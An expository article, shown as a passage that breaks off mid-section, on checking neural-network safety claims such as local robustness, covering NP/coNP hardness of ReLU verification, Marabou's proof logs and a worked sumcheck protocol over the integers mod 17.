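# Interactive Proofs for Safety Claims That Have No Known Short Certificate

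## Safety claims about every input, and what it takes to check them

In an interactive proof, a party with little computing power checks a claim by asking random questions of a far more powerful party that it has no reason to trust. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory computational problems require, introduced the idea in 1985. By 1990 they had shown that this questioning can confirm claims for which nobody knows a short written proof. Many safety claims about neural networks are of this kind. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which come from training on examples rather than from a programmer's choice. Anyone relying on one in a car or an aircraft would want to know that it behaves acceptably on every input it could receive. A single bad input refutes that claim, but testing can confirm it only by covering every possible input.

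### A claim about one image

Take a network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its output is ten scores, one for each digit, and the digit with the highest score is the answer. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can alter the answer of even very accurate networks. Local robustness is the property that this cannot happen near a given image. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define it for a network f and an image x̂ as follows, where ε and δ are small constants:

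for all x: if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

For a classifier, the answer usually matters more than the exact scores. Suppose x̂ is a picture of a 7, and let R be the set of images in which every pixel is within 0.01 of its value in x̂. The claim is then that, for all x in R, the score for 7 is higher than every other score. Cordeiro and colleagues give the general pattern as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where P specifies the inputs under discussion and Q the acceptable outputs. The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, also fits this pattern. Its networks use five measurements to advise an aircraft on avoiding collisions, and one of its properties is that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

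A statement of this form is a universal claim, and an input on which it fails is a violating input. Checking a violating input means confirming that it lies in R, running the network on it once and looking at the answer, no matter who found the input or how.

No single image can prove a true claim the way a counterexample refutes a false one. Testing a million images from R rules out only those million as counterexamples. With the usual 256 grey levels, a tolerance of 0.01 lets each pixel move by up to two levels in either direction. Even a completely black pixel, which can only get lighter, has three permitted values, so R contains at least 3^784 images, a number with 375 digits. In the mathematical version, where pixels are real numbers, R is infinite.

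Even when confirmed, a claim of this kind covers only images close to one picture. Nobody has precisely defined the set of all images the network will receive in use, so the common workaround, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, is to specify small regions around the training images. No proof technique settles how well those regions represent the images received in use.

### NP, coNP and UNSAT

Complexity theory has precise terms for the difference between refuting a universal claim and confirming one. A certificate is a fixed piece of text that a checker reads without asking questions. It is short if its length is at most some polynomial in the size of the statement, such as n² for a statement of n symbols. NP is the class of problems whose true instances have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time, and whose false instances have none. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable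 Computing* (Wang, 2025) compares this kind of proof to one in a book, where the reader has the whole text but cannot ask the author anything.

The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. A Boolean formula combines true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to the variables makes the formula true. Such an assignment is the certificate. SAT is also NP-complete, which means that a fast program can translate any problem in NP into SAT.

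For problems in coNP, the false instances are the ones with short certificates. UNSAT, the problem of confirming that a formula has no satisfying assignment, is the standard coNP-complete problem. The formula (x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y) belongs to UNSAT, and a table of its four possible assignments proves it. For a formula with 300 variables, the table would have 2^300 rows. Other proofs are often far shorter than the table, but no known proof method gives a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula.

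### Why networks are as hard as formulas

Most theory on this subject concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is either on or off. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues argued that finding a violating input for such a network is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the input region and the bad outputs. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, accepted the statement but found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof. Their repairs show where the difficulty lies.

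The simple way to place the problem in NP is to guess a violating input and run the network on it. This requires a violating input short enough to write down, and Katz and colleagues gave no reason why one should exist, given that inputs are real numbers. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are on and which are off. Fixing that pattern turns the whole network into a set of linear equations, and linear programming (the standard method for systems of linear equations and inequalities) can determine in polynomial time whether any input satisfies them. The extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), uses this argument to show that if a violating input exists, then one of polynomial length exists, which can serve as a short certificate.

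The other half builds a network from a formula in which every clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied is a restricted form of SAT that is still NP-complete. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which equals 1 if at least one of the three variables is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the values of its clauses, so for a formula with three clauses, an output of 3 means that the assignment satisfies the formula.

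The last step is to exclude inputs such as 0.4, because a network accepts any real number. The gadget that Katz and colleagues first used for this allowed every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replace it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero exactly when x is 0 or 1. If a "bad output" is one where every gadget outputs zero and the clause total is at its maximum, the network has an input that produces a bad output exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

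The network is safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so confirming safety is coNP-complete, as hard as UNSAT. Sälzer and Lange show that finding a violating input stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, however, checking every on/off pattern solves the problem in polynomial time. The hardness result is also only about the worst case. The networks in the proof encode logical formulas, and whether trained image classifiers are typically that hard to verify has to be tested by experiment.

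### What exactly is missing

No one knows whether every true safety claim about a ReLU network has a short certificate. If every such claim had one, every unsatisfiable formula would too, since one could translate the formula into a network and certify the network. UNSAT would then lie in NP, and with it all of coNP, so the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every true safety claim has a short certificate. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) state this equivalence in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, and add that NP = coNP is a major open problem and might be false. Most complexity theorists expect it to be false.

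Two mistakes are common here. The first is to conclude that a problem lies outside NP if P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Wang does this for the related problem of confirming that a graph has no path through all its nodes. The conclusion does not follow, because P and NP could differ even if NP and coNP are equal. The second mistake is to assume that a particular claim has no small proof because there is no guarantee that every true claim has one. Many individual claims do have small proofs, and network verifiers find them every day.

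### What network verifiers write down

A network verifier takes a network and a universal claim and tries either to find an input that violates the claim or to establish that none exists. Following a convention from logic, it reports SAT in the first case and UNSAT in the second. After a SAT report, users can check the violating input themselves. To accept an UNSAT report without a proof, they have to trust a large program, and these programs contain bugs and use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers it close to infeasible to verify a mature network verifier directly. Instead, the verifier can log a proof that a much simpler program can check.

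Isac and colleagues added such a log in 2022 to Marabou, a widely used network verifier. Marabou first treats the network as a linear program and leaves out the condition that each ReLU is on or off. If this relaxed problem has no solution, the claim is true. If it has a solution that also satisfies that condition, the solution is a violating input. Otherwise Marabou picks a ReLU, splits the problem into one part with the ReLU on and one with it off, and repeats this on each part. The splits form a tree, and the claim is true if every leaf ends in a contradiction.

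The log is a copy of this tree with a proof at each leaf. The proofs use Farkas' lemma, which says that if a set of linear equations with bounds on the variables has no solution, then some weighted sum of the equations contradicts the bounds. The equations require the left-hand side of this sum to equal zero, but the bounds force it below zero. Each leaf only has to record the weights, one number per equation.

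Their toy example has two ReLUs in a row. The first receives x₁ − x₂, and the second receives −2 times the first's output and produces the network's output y. The claim is that no input with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1 gives a y between 0.25 and 0.5. The entire proof has three leaves, each ruling out one case. If the first ReLU is off, x₁ − x₂ must be at most 0, but the bounds make it at least 1. If the first is on and the second is off, y is 0, which is below 0.25. If both are on, the second ReLU's input b₂ must be at least 0. Combining the equations with the logged weights then gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0, which is impossible because the bounds make the left side at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2.

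To check a log, a program walks the tree, confirms that each split covers both states of some ReLU, and does one such sum at each leaf. In the 2022 experiments on ACAS Xu, Marabou reported UNSAT on 113 of 180 queries, and the logs for these queries had over 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 of the leaves, probably because of rounding. A slower, more exact solver confirmed that all 77 were contradictory, so the verdicts were correct despite the errors in the proofs. Logging added 5.7% to the running time on average.

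The method's weak point is the number of leaves. Each split can double it, so a network with n ReLUs can need up to 2ⁿ. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which is small by modern standards, and 2^300 is about 10^90. Actual runs come nowhere near that figure because verifiers avoid many splits by computing tighter bounds on each neuron, which are often enough to show that a ReLU is always on or always off. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still describes a search tree that grows exponentially, which verifiers limit with pruning heuristics. Heuristics that keep the tree small for one network are not guaranteed to do so for another.

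In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) later measured the size of Marabou's logs by counting the weight vectors in them, both those at the leaves and those that justify derived bounds. They then traced which derived bounds each contradiction used and deleted the rest.

| Benchmark | ReLUs per network | Average log, in vectors | After minimisation |
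|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 |
| MNIST digit classifier | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 |

The averages make the method look better than it is, since they cover only the queries that every variant finished. On ACAS Xu, the original logging ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of 180 queries. The simplest form of minimisation reduced that to zero and raised the number of confirmed claims from 82 to 107, but 29 queries then hit the five-hour limit. The digit classifier is close to the example above, since its queries test robustness around single images, with a separate query for each of the nine wrong answers. Marabou confirmed 107 of 189 such queries with the original logs and 122 with the most successful variant. Checking an original log took 27 minutes on average, longer than the 21 minutes for the verification itself, and minimisation cut the checking to under five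 minutes.

Other work makes the logs more trustworthy or each entry smaller. Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore rebuilt it inside a theorem prover, where they could prove it correct, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) replaces rounded numbers with exact fractions and shows that a contradiction in d dimensions needs at most d + 1 non-zero weights, which bounds the size of a leaf but not the number of leaves.

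In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose to shrink the tree itself. They would prove the claim for a smaller network, then prove separately that the smaller network's outputs cover every output of the original. They expect much shorter logs but had not yet measured any. Proving that any of these improvements keeps every log short would also prove NP = coNP, which is an open question. For Boolean formulas, the largest solver logs already run to terabytes.

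### Questions in place of a document

All of this assumes that a proof is a text. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed a broader notion, in which the checker may flip coins and ask questions. An interactive proof has two parties. The prover has unlimited computing power, and nobody trusts it. The verifier is trusted but weak: it runs in polynomial time, so the whole exchange is short, and it can use random numbers. (A program like Marabou, powerful and complicated and possibly wrong, would sit on the prover's side.) At the end the verifier accepts or rejects, and the protocol must meet two conditions:

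- Completeness: if the claim is true, the verifier accepts an honest prover with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

The thresholds are conventional, because repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict shrinks the probability of error exponentially. A few hundred repetitions make it negligible. IP is the class of problems that have such a protocol.

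Suppose Anna cannot tell red from green. She has two balls that look identical to her, and Ben claims that they differ in colour. He cannot prove this in writing, because she cannot check a statement like "the left one is red". Instead, she takes one ball in each hand, puts her hands behind her back, and flips a coin to decide whether to swap the balls. She then shows them to Ben and asks whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same, he can only guess, and he will be right half the time. In that case, he would answer correctly twenty times in a row less than once in a million attempts.

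Anna is convinced because Ben had to answer before he could know how the coin had fallen, but she has no proof she could pass on. A list of twenty coin flips and twenty correct answers proves nothing to a third person, because anybody could have made it up afterwards.

The same trick works on Wang's example of a universal claim in arithmetic. A number a is a square modulo n if some x exists for which x² and a leave the same remainder on division by n. The claim that a is not a square is therefore a claim about every x. Take n = 7, where the non-zero squares are 1, 2 and 4. The verifier secretly picks a random r from 1 to 6, flips a coin to choose between r² and a·r², sends the remainder of the chosen number, and asks the prover which one it chose. For a = 3, which is not a square, the second option always gives 3, 5 or 6, so an honest prover can tell them apart every time. For a = 2, which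 is a square, both options give 1, 2 and 4 equally often, so the prover can only guess. With large n, the prover needs substantial computing power and the verifier needs very little. This problem also has a short certificate (the prime factors of n), so it illustrates the method but doesn't show that the method works for problems outside NP.

Testing a network on random images from R can miss an input that violates the claim, and the rarer such inputs are, the more likely testing is to miss them. In an interactive proof, the error bound holds for every false claim, even one that fails on a single input out of 10^374, because the only randomness comes from the verifier's own coin flips.

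Interaction adds nothing if the verifier doesn't toss coins. Suppose Anna swapped the balls on every odd round. Ben could work out the rule and give perfect answers about two red balls. A prover can predict every question from a verifier that uses no randomness, so he can write out the whole conversation beforehand. The verifier then checks that each question is the one it would have asked and that the conversation ends in acceptance. This transcript is a short certificate, because the exchange itself was short. If the claim is false, no such transcript exists, because a verifier without coins accepts with probability 0 or 1, and the soundness condition rules out 1. The problems that such a verifier can handle are therefore exactly those in NP. Questioning a prover can help with UNSAT beyond what NP already allows only if the verifier uses randomness.

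## The sumcheck protocol: proving that no violating input exists

In December 1989, four computer scientists found a way for a weak verifier to check that a Boolean formula has no satisfying assignment. Any claim in coNP, including the claim that a ReLU network has no violating input, can be translated into this form, so their result implies that coNP ⊆ IP. The modern form of the method is called the sumcheck protocol, and it needs little more than school algebra. The verifier rewrites the formula as a polynomial, and the prover argues that the polynomial's values add up to zero.

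### A month in 1989

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992) that theorists had generally believed IP was little larger than NP and did not contain coNP-complete problems. They already knew interactive proofs for a few problems that might lie outside NP, such as confirming that two networks of points and lines are not relabelled copies of each other. Lance Fortnow had contributed to the belief that coNP-complete problems were out of reach. In 1988 he and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle, a function that everyone can query but nobody can inspect, and showed that some coNP problems have no interactive proof when the prover and verifier can query it.

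The dates here come from Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990). On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan announced by e-mail that he had an interactive proof for a quantity called the permanent, but it needed several provers who could not talk to each other. Fortnow kept asking whether one prover would be enough. By 11 December he, Nisan, Carsten Lund and Howard Karloff had a single-prover protocol, which they e-mailed to about three dozen colleagues two days later. Babai guesses that more than a dozen people then competed to find out how far the method could go. Adi Shamir succeeded first, on 26 December, with a proof that IP = PSPACE.

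PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It contains all of NP and coNP, as well as problems such as deciding who wins a board game of limited length. Shamir's *IP = PSPACE* (1992) showed that every problem in this class has an interactive proof. Theorists already knew that no problem outside PSPACE has one, because a program can go through all possible conversations between prover and verifier one at a time, reusing the same memory, and work out how often the best possible prover would succeed.

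Suppose a table has a row for each of n workers and a column for each of n jobs, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent of the table is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting the satisfying assignments of a formula reduces to computing a permanent, so a protocol for permanents can also confirm that the count is zero.

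Lund and colleagues' protocol shrinks the table step by step. The permanent of a large table is a weighted sum of the permanents of smaller ones, so a prover who lies about the large table must also lie about at least one of the smaller ones. The verifier doesn't know which, and checking them all would take too long, so it combines the claims two at a time. For two r by r tables C and D, it considers the mixtures C + x(D − C), which equal C at x = 0 and D at x = 1. The permanent of the mixture is a polynomial in x of degree at most r, and the verifier asks the prover for its coefficients. A prover who has lied about C or D must send a wrong polynomial, because the true one would contradict the false claim at x = 0 or x = 1. The verifier then picks a random x and keeps only that mixture. With high probability the prover's polynomial gives the wrong permanent for it, so a single false claim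 replaces the two earlier claims. The verifier repeats this process until it reaches a table with one entry, which it can read.

Proving a claim by way of permanents can require a very large matrix. In Babai's fable, Merlin has to convince King Arthur that 150 knights cannot sit at a round table without quarrelling neighbours, and turning this claim into one about a permanent takes a matrix with 103,680,300 rows. Babai and Fortnow soon found a way to work with the formula directly, as did Shamir, and today's textbooks present the sumcheck protocol in this form. The permanent protocol already implied coNP ⊆ IP, although Wang also credits Shamir with that result.

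### From a formula to a sum

Arithmetization replaces a Boolean formula with a polynomial that has the same value whenever the variables are 0 or 1. As in the networks built from formulas, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Three rules are enough:

- "not A" becomes 1 − A
- "A and B" becomes A·B
- "A or B" becomes A + B − A·B

The last rule follows from the other two, since "A or B" means that A and B are not both false, and 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B) multiplies out to A + B − A·B.

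Take the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂). Its last clause requires x₂ to be false. The first clause then requires x₁ to be true and the middle clause requires it to be false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The first clause becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The middle clause becomes (1 − x₁) + x₂ − (1 − x₁)x₂, which simplifies to 1 − x₁ + x₁x₂, and the last becomes 1 − x₂. The whole formula turns into

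g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁ + x₁x₂)(1 − x₂)

On each of the four 0/1 inputs, g is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. Adding up the four values therefore counts the satisfying assignments:

g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0

The claim that the formula is unsatisfiable is now the claim that the sum of g over all 0/1 inputs is 0. Anyone can do the addition for two variables, but a formula with 300 variables gives a sum of 2^300 terms, and the problem is no easier to solve than before. But the claim is now about a polynomial instead of true and false, and a polynomial also has values at inputs such as 3 and 5, which mean nothing as truth values.

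The verifier should leave the polynomial in factored form, with one factor per clause, because multiplying it out could produce exponentially many terms. The factored polynomial is about as long as the formula, and evaluating it at a given point takes a few operations per clause.

The protocol also depends on the degree of g in each variable, which is the highest power of that variable in g. If no variable appears twice in the same clause, each factor of g has degree at most 1 in each variable, so the degree of g in a variable is at most the number of clauses that contain it. In the example, two clauses contain x₁ and three contain x₂, so the degrees are 2 and 3.

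All calculations take place in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except 0. The integers modulo a prime p form such a field. In the integers mod 17, only the remainder on division by 17 matters, so 11 + 9 = 3 and −6 = 11. A finite field keeps the numbers short and lets the verifier pick an element at random, with each equally likely.

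### One variable per round

Suppose g has n variables and the prover claims that g sums to a given value, here 0, over all 0/1 inputs. The protocol removes the variables one at a time. In the first round, the prover leaves x₁ free and sums g over all 0/1 values of the other variables, which gives a polynomial s₁ in x₁ alone. The full sum splits into s₁(0), where x₁ = 0, and s₁(1), where x₁ = 1, so s₁(0) + s₁(1) must equal the claimed total.

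The verifier can check that addition but doesn't know whether s₁ is the right polynomial. It therefore picks a random field element r₁ and asks the prover to justify the value s₁(r₁). This value should equal the sum of g(r₁, x₂, …, xₙ) over the 0/1 values of the remaining variables, which is a claim of the same form with half as many terms. Round i goes as follows:

1. The prover sends a one-variable polynomial sᵢ as a list of coefficients.
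2. The verifier rejects if the degree of sᵢ exceeds the degree of g in xᵢ, or if sᵢ(0) + sᵢ(1) differs from the current claimed value.
3. The verifier draws a random field element rᵢ and announces it. The value sᵢ(rᵢ) is the claim for the next round.

After n rounds, every variable has a number in its place and no sum remains. The prover's last claim is that g(r₁, …, rₙ) has a certain value. The verifier evaluates g there itself, using the factored form, and accepts if the two values agree.

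In the example the honest prover starts by computing g(x₁, 0) + g(x₁, 1). With x₂ = 0 the three factors are x₁, 1 − x₁ and 1. With x₂ = 1 the last factor is 0. The first message is therefore

s₁(x₁) = x₁ − x₁²

The verifier confirms that s₁ has degree 2, as allowed, and that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 0 + 0 = 0. Suppose it then draws the challenge 3. Since s₁(3) = 3 − 9 = −6, which is 11 mod 17, the prover must now show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 11.

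For the second message the prover puts 3 in place of x₁ and leaves x₂ open:

s₂(x₂) = (3 − 2x₂)(−2 + 3x₂)(1 − x₂)

The prover sends this polynomial with its coefficients reduced mod 17, as 11 + 2x₂ + 15x₂² + 6x₂³. It equals 3·(−2)·1 = −6 ≡ 11 (mod 17) at x₂ = 0 and 0 at x₂ = 1, so the sum is 11, as required. The verifier then draws the challenge 5. At x₂ = 5, the polynomial equals (−7)·13·(−4) = 364, which is 7 mod 17.

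The verifier now computes g(3, 5) from the formula's own polynomial. The factors are 3 + 5 − 15 = −7, 1 − 3 + 15 = 13, and 1 − 5 = −4. Their product is 364, or 7 mod 17. This matches the prover's value, so the verifier accepts.

An honest prover passes every check whatever the challenges, so the verifier always accepts true claims, which is more than the definition of an interactive proof requires. The exchange is also short. For a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses of three literals each (a literal is a variable or its negation), the degrees of all the variables add up to at most 3,000. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, so the prover sends at most 3,300 numbers. At 301 bits each, they fill about 124 kilobytes. However, an honest prover that computes these numbers by direct addition needs time exponential in the number of variables.

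### A prover who claims 0 for a satisfiable formula

Without its last clause, the formula becomes (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂). Two assignments satisfy it, both with x₂ true. Its polynomial is

h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁ + x₁x₂)

and the true sum is 2. Suppose a prover nevertheless claims that the formula is unsatisfiable, so that the sum is 0.

The true first polynomial is 1 + x₁ − x₁², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2. The verifier expects 0 and would reject it immediately, so the cheating prover has to send a different polynomial of degree at most 2 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0. It could reuse x₁ − x₁², the honest message from the three-clause formula, but this is 1 less than the true polynomial everywhere, so no challenge could make the two agree.

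A cleverer prover picks a polynomial that agrees with the true one at as many points as possible, such as −1 + 4x₁ − 2x₁². Its values at 0 and 1 are −1 and 1, which add up to 0. Subtracting it from the true polynomial leaves x₁² − 3x₁ + 2 = (x₁ − 1)(x₁ − 2), so the two agree only at 1 and 2. The verifier has a 2 in 17 chance of drawing one of these values. If it does, the prover's next claim is true, and the prover can answer honestly for the rest of the protocol without being caught.

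With the challenges 3 and 5 from before, the lie survives the first round but not the second. All values are mod 17:

| | True polynomial | Prover's polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 + x₁ − x₁² | −1 + 4x₁ − 2x₁² |
| Value at 0 plus value at 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Value at challenge 3 | 12 | 10 |
| Round 2 | −6 + 13x₂ − 6x₂² | −8 + 16x₂ − 7x₂² |
| Value at 0 plus value at 1 | 12 | 10 |
| Value at challenge 5 | 11 | 16 |

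After the first challenge, the prover has to defend the value 10, but the true value is 12. It must send another wrong polynomial, and it again picks one that agrees with the true polynomial at 1 and 2. The verifier draws 5, computes h(3, 5) = (−7)·13 = −91 = 11, and rejects because the prover's value is 16.

A prover who plays this way escapes detection if either challenge is 1 or 2, which happens with probability 1 − (15/17)² = 64/289, or about 22%. No strategy does better, because two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree on at most two points.

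The verifier caught this prover only when it evaluated h itself. Every earlier message had passed the consistency checks, which a cheating prover can always arrange. Wang describes a prover that runs the protocol correctly for the wrong polynomial. In the simplest case, it sends the zero polynomial in every round and passes each consistency check because 0 + 0 = 0. The verifier would accept every time without the final evaluation, but with it accepts only if h(r₁, r₂) = 0, which is true for 31 of the 289 possible pairs of challenges.

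The degree check is just as necessary. Over the integers mod 17, a polynomial of degree at most 16 can take any chosen values at the 17 points. If the verifier accepted any degree, the prover could send a polynomial that equals the true one everywhere except at 0, where it takes whatever value makes the sum 0. The prover would then escape detection with probability 16/17. When the degree must be low, any false polynomial the prover sends differs from the true one at nearly every point.

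### The error bound

The general bound relies on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots in a field. Each root a lets us divide the polynomial by (x − a), which lowers the degree by 1, so this can happen at most d times. The argument fails when the modulus is not prime. For example, x² − 1 has degree 2 but four roots (1, 3, 5 and 7) in the integers mod 8.

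Suppose the claim at the start of round i is false, and let dᵢ be the degree of the polynomial in xᵢ. If the prover sends the true polynomial, its values at 0 and 1 add up to the true value instead of the claimed one, and the verifier rejects. If the prover sends a wrong polynomial, its difference from the true one is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most dᵢ. The random challenge is a root of this difference with probability at most dᵢ/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. If the challenge is not a root, the claim for the next round is also false.

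A false claim can therefore become true only when a challenge hits a root. If that never happens, the prover enters the final check with a false value for a single point, and the verifier finds out by evaluating the polynomial there. The probability that some round goes wrong is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate rounds:

Pr[verifier accepts a false claim] ≤ (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / |F|

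The three-clause polynomial has degrees 2 and 3 in its two variables, so if a prover falsely claimed that its sum was 1, for example, the verifier would accept with probability at most 5/17, about 29%. For the two-clause polynomial the bound is 4/17, or 23.5%, slightly above the 22% that the best cheating prover achieves. Lecture notes often give a looser bound. In *The sum-check protocol*, Wu multiplies the number of variables by the total degree, counting a term such as x₁x₂ as degree 2. The three-clause polynomial has two variables and total degree 5, so this formula gives 10/17.

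An error of 29% is useless in practice, but it comes entirely from the tiny field. In a field with about 2^128 elements, the bound for the example falls to 5/2^128, roughly 1.5 × 10^−38. For 1,000 clauses of three literals, it is at most 3,000/2^128, or about 9 × 10^−36. Each bit added to the field elements halves the error, so using a larger field takes much less work than repeating the protocol over a small one.

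The bound does not depend on how many assignments satisfy the formula. For example, only one of 2^300 assignments satisfies "x₁ and x₂ and … and x₃₀₀". The formula's polynomial is the product x₁x₂…x₃₀₀, and summing it over all variables but the first gives s₁(x₁) = x₁. A prover who claims that the full sum is 0 must send a polynomial of degree at most 1 whose values at 0 and 1 add to 0. This polynomial can equal x₁ at no more than one point of the field, so the two differ almost everywhere, even though the satisfying assignment changes only one of 2^300 terms in the sum. With a prime just above 2^300, the verifier accepts the false claim with probability below 300/2^300, or about 10^−88.

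### Why the field must be larger than the count

The error bound applies to the sum computed in the field, which is the number of satisfying assignments modulo p. The prover claims that the number itself is 0. A field sum of 0 implies this only if no possible positive count is a multiple of p.

Sumcheck over the integers mod 17 can fail with as few as five variables. The formula (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₄) and (x₁ or x₅) is true whenever x₁ is true, which covers 16 assignments. It is also true when x₁ is false and the other four variables are true, so the number of satisfying assignments is 17, which is 0 mod 17. A prover who claims that the sum is 0 in the field would be right, could answer every question truthfully, and would convince the verifier with certainty that the formula is unsatisfiable. Repeating the protocol with new challenges would not help, because none of the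 prover's messages is wrong.

A formula with n variables has at most 2^n satisfying assignments, so reducing the count modulo a prime above 2^n doesn't change it. The two-variable examples are safe because their counts cannot exceed 4. *IP = PSPACE* (Friggstad and Put, 2019) uses a larger prime p, between d·2^n and d·2^(n+1), where d is an upper bound on the degree. This preserves the count and also keeps a lying prover's chance of escaping detection in any one round below 1/2^n. The prover chooses the prime, which is harmless because every prime in that range works and the verifier can check in polynomial time that the number is prime. The protocol for permanents also needs a large prime to preserve the value being computed. An n by n table of zeros and ones can have a permanent as large as n! (the product of the numbers from 1 to n), so Lund and colleagues take a prime between n! and 2·n!.

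A 128-bit prime is greater than 2^127, so it is large enough for any formula with up to 127 variables. With 300 variables, a prover that could choose the prime might find a 128-bit one that divides the count. The verifier can instead use a 301-bit prime or draw a 128-bit prime at random. A random 128-bit prime almost never divides a positive count, because a count of at most 2^300 has at most two prime factors above 2^127, and there are more than 10^36 primes of 128 bits.

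A large field can still be unsuitable. Computers handle fields with 2^128 elements very efficiently, but 1 + 1 = 0 in these fields. Adding zeros and ones there shows only whether the number of ones is odd or even, so any formula with an even number of satisfying assignments would look unsatisfiable.

### Challenges without secrets

The sumcheck verifier announces each random number as soon as it draws it, whereas Anna had to hide her coin flip from Ben in the test with the two balls. The prover may also know the verifier's entire program. Babai proposed interactive proofs with public coins at about the same time as Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed theirs with private coins. Goldwasser and Sipser later proved that the two versions can handle the same problems. Wu attributes the ability to handle coNP to private coins, but the sumcheck protocol doesn't need them.

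As in Anna's test, the order of events protects the verifier, because the prover has to commit to a polynomial before it learns the challenge. Suppose the prover who claims 0 for the two-clause formula knew in advance that the first challenge would be 3. It could then send 10 − 2x₁ − x₁². The values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 7, which add up to 17, or 0 modulo 17. At 3 the value is −5, or 12 modulo 17, which is exactly what the true polynomial gives. Every later claim would then be true, so the verifier would not detect the false one.

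### Alternating quantifiers

A claim in coNP needs only one "for all". Shamir's theorem also covers statements in which "for all" and "there exists" alternate any number of times, such as "for every move there is a reply such that for every next move there is a reply …". If P is the polynomial for the rest of the statement, "for all x" becomes the product P(0)·P(1), and "there exists x" becomes 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)). Both operations multiply two copies of the polynomial, which can double its degree in the other variables. After n quantifiers the degree can be 2^n times the original, and the prover's messages would be too long for the verifier to read. Because x² = x when x is 0 or 1, one can replace P by the straight line (1 − x)P(0) + xP(1), which has degree 1 in x and the same values at 0 and 1. For example, this turns x₁ − x₁² into 0. The old and new polynomials differ elsewhere in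 the field, so every replacement needs its own round. The prover sends the polynomial from before the replacement, restricted to the variable in question. The verifier checks that the line through its values at 0 and 1 gives the current claim, and then draws a fresh challenge for that variable. Friggstad and Put arrive at roughly n² rounds instead of n. Shamir's own proof keeps the degrees low by giving variables new names after each "for all", and Alexander Shen simplified it shortly afterwards by introducing the replacement by straight lines.

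## Turning a neural network property into a sum

The sumcheck protocol verifies the sum of a polynomial's values over every assignment of 0 or 1 to its variables. A claim about a neural network concerns pixels and weights, so it must first be turned into such a sum. Let V be a function that takes an input written in bits and outputs 1 if the input lies in the region R and violates the property, and 0 otherwise. The sum of V over all bit strings is the number of violating inputs in R, so the network is safe on R exactly when the sum is 0. V must then be written as a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate quickly.

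### One neuron and two properties

Take a neuron with three inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. On these inputs its output equals

m(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃

If exactly two inputs are 1, one of the first three products is 1 and the other terms are 0. If all three inputs are 1, those products add up to 3 and the last term reduces the total to 1.

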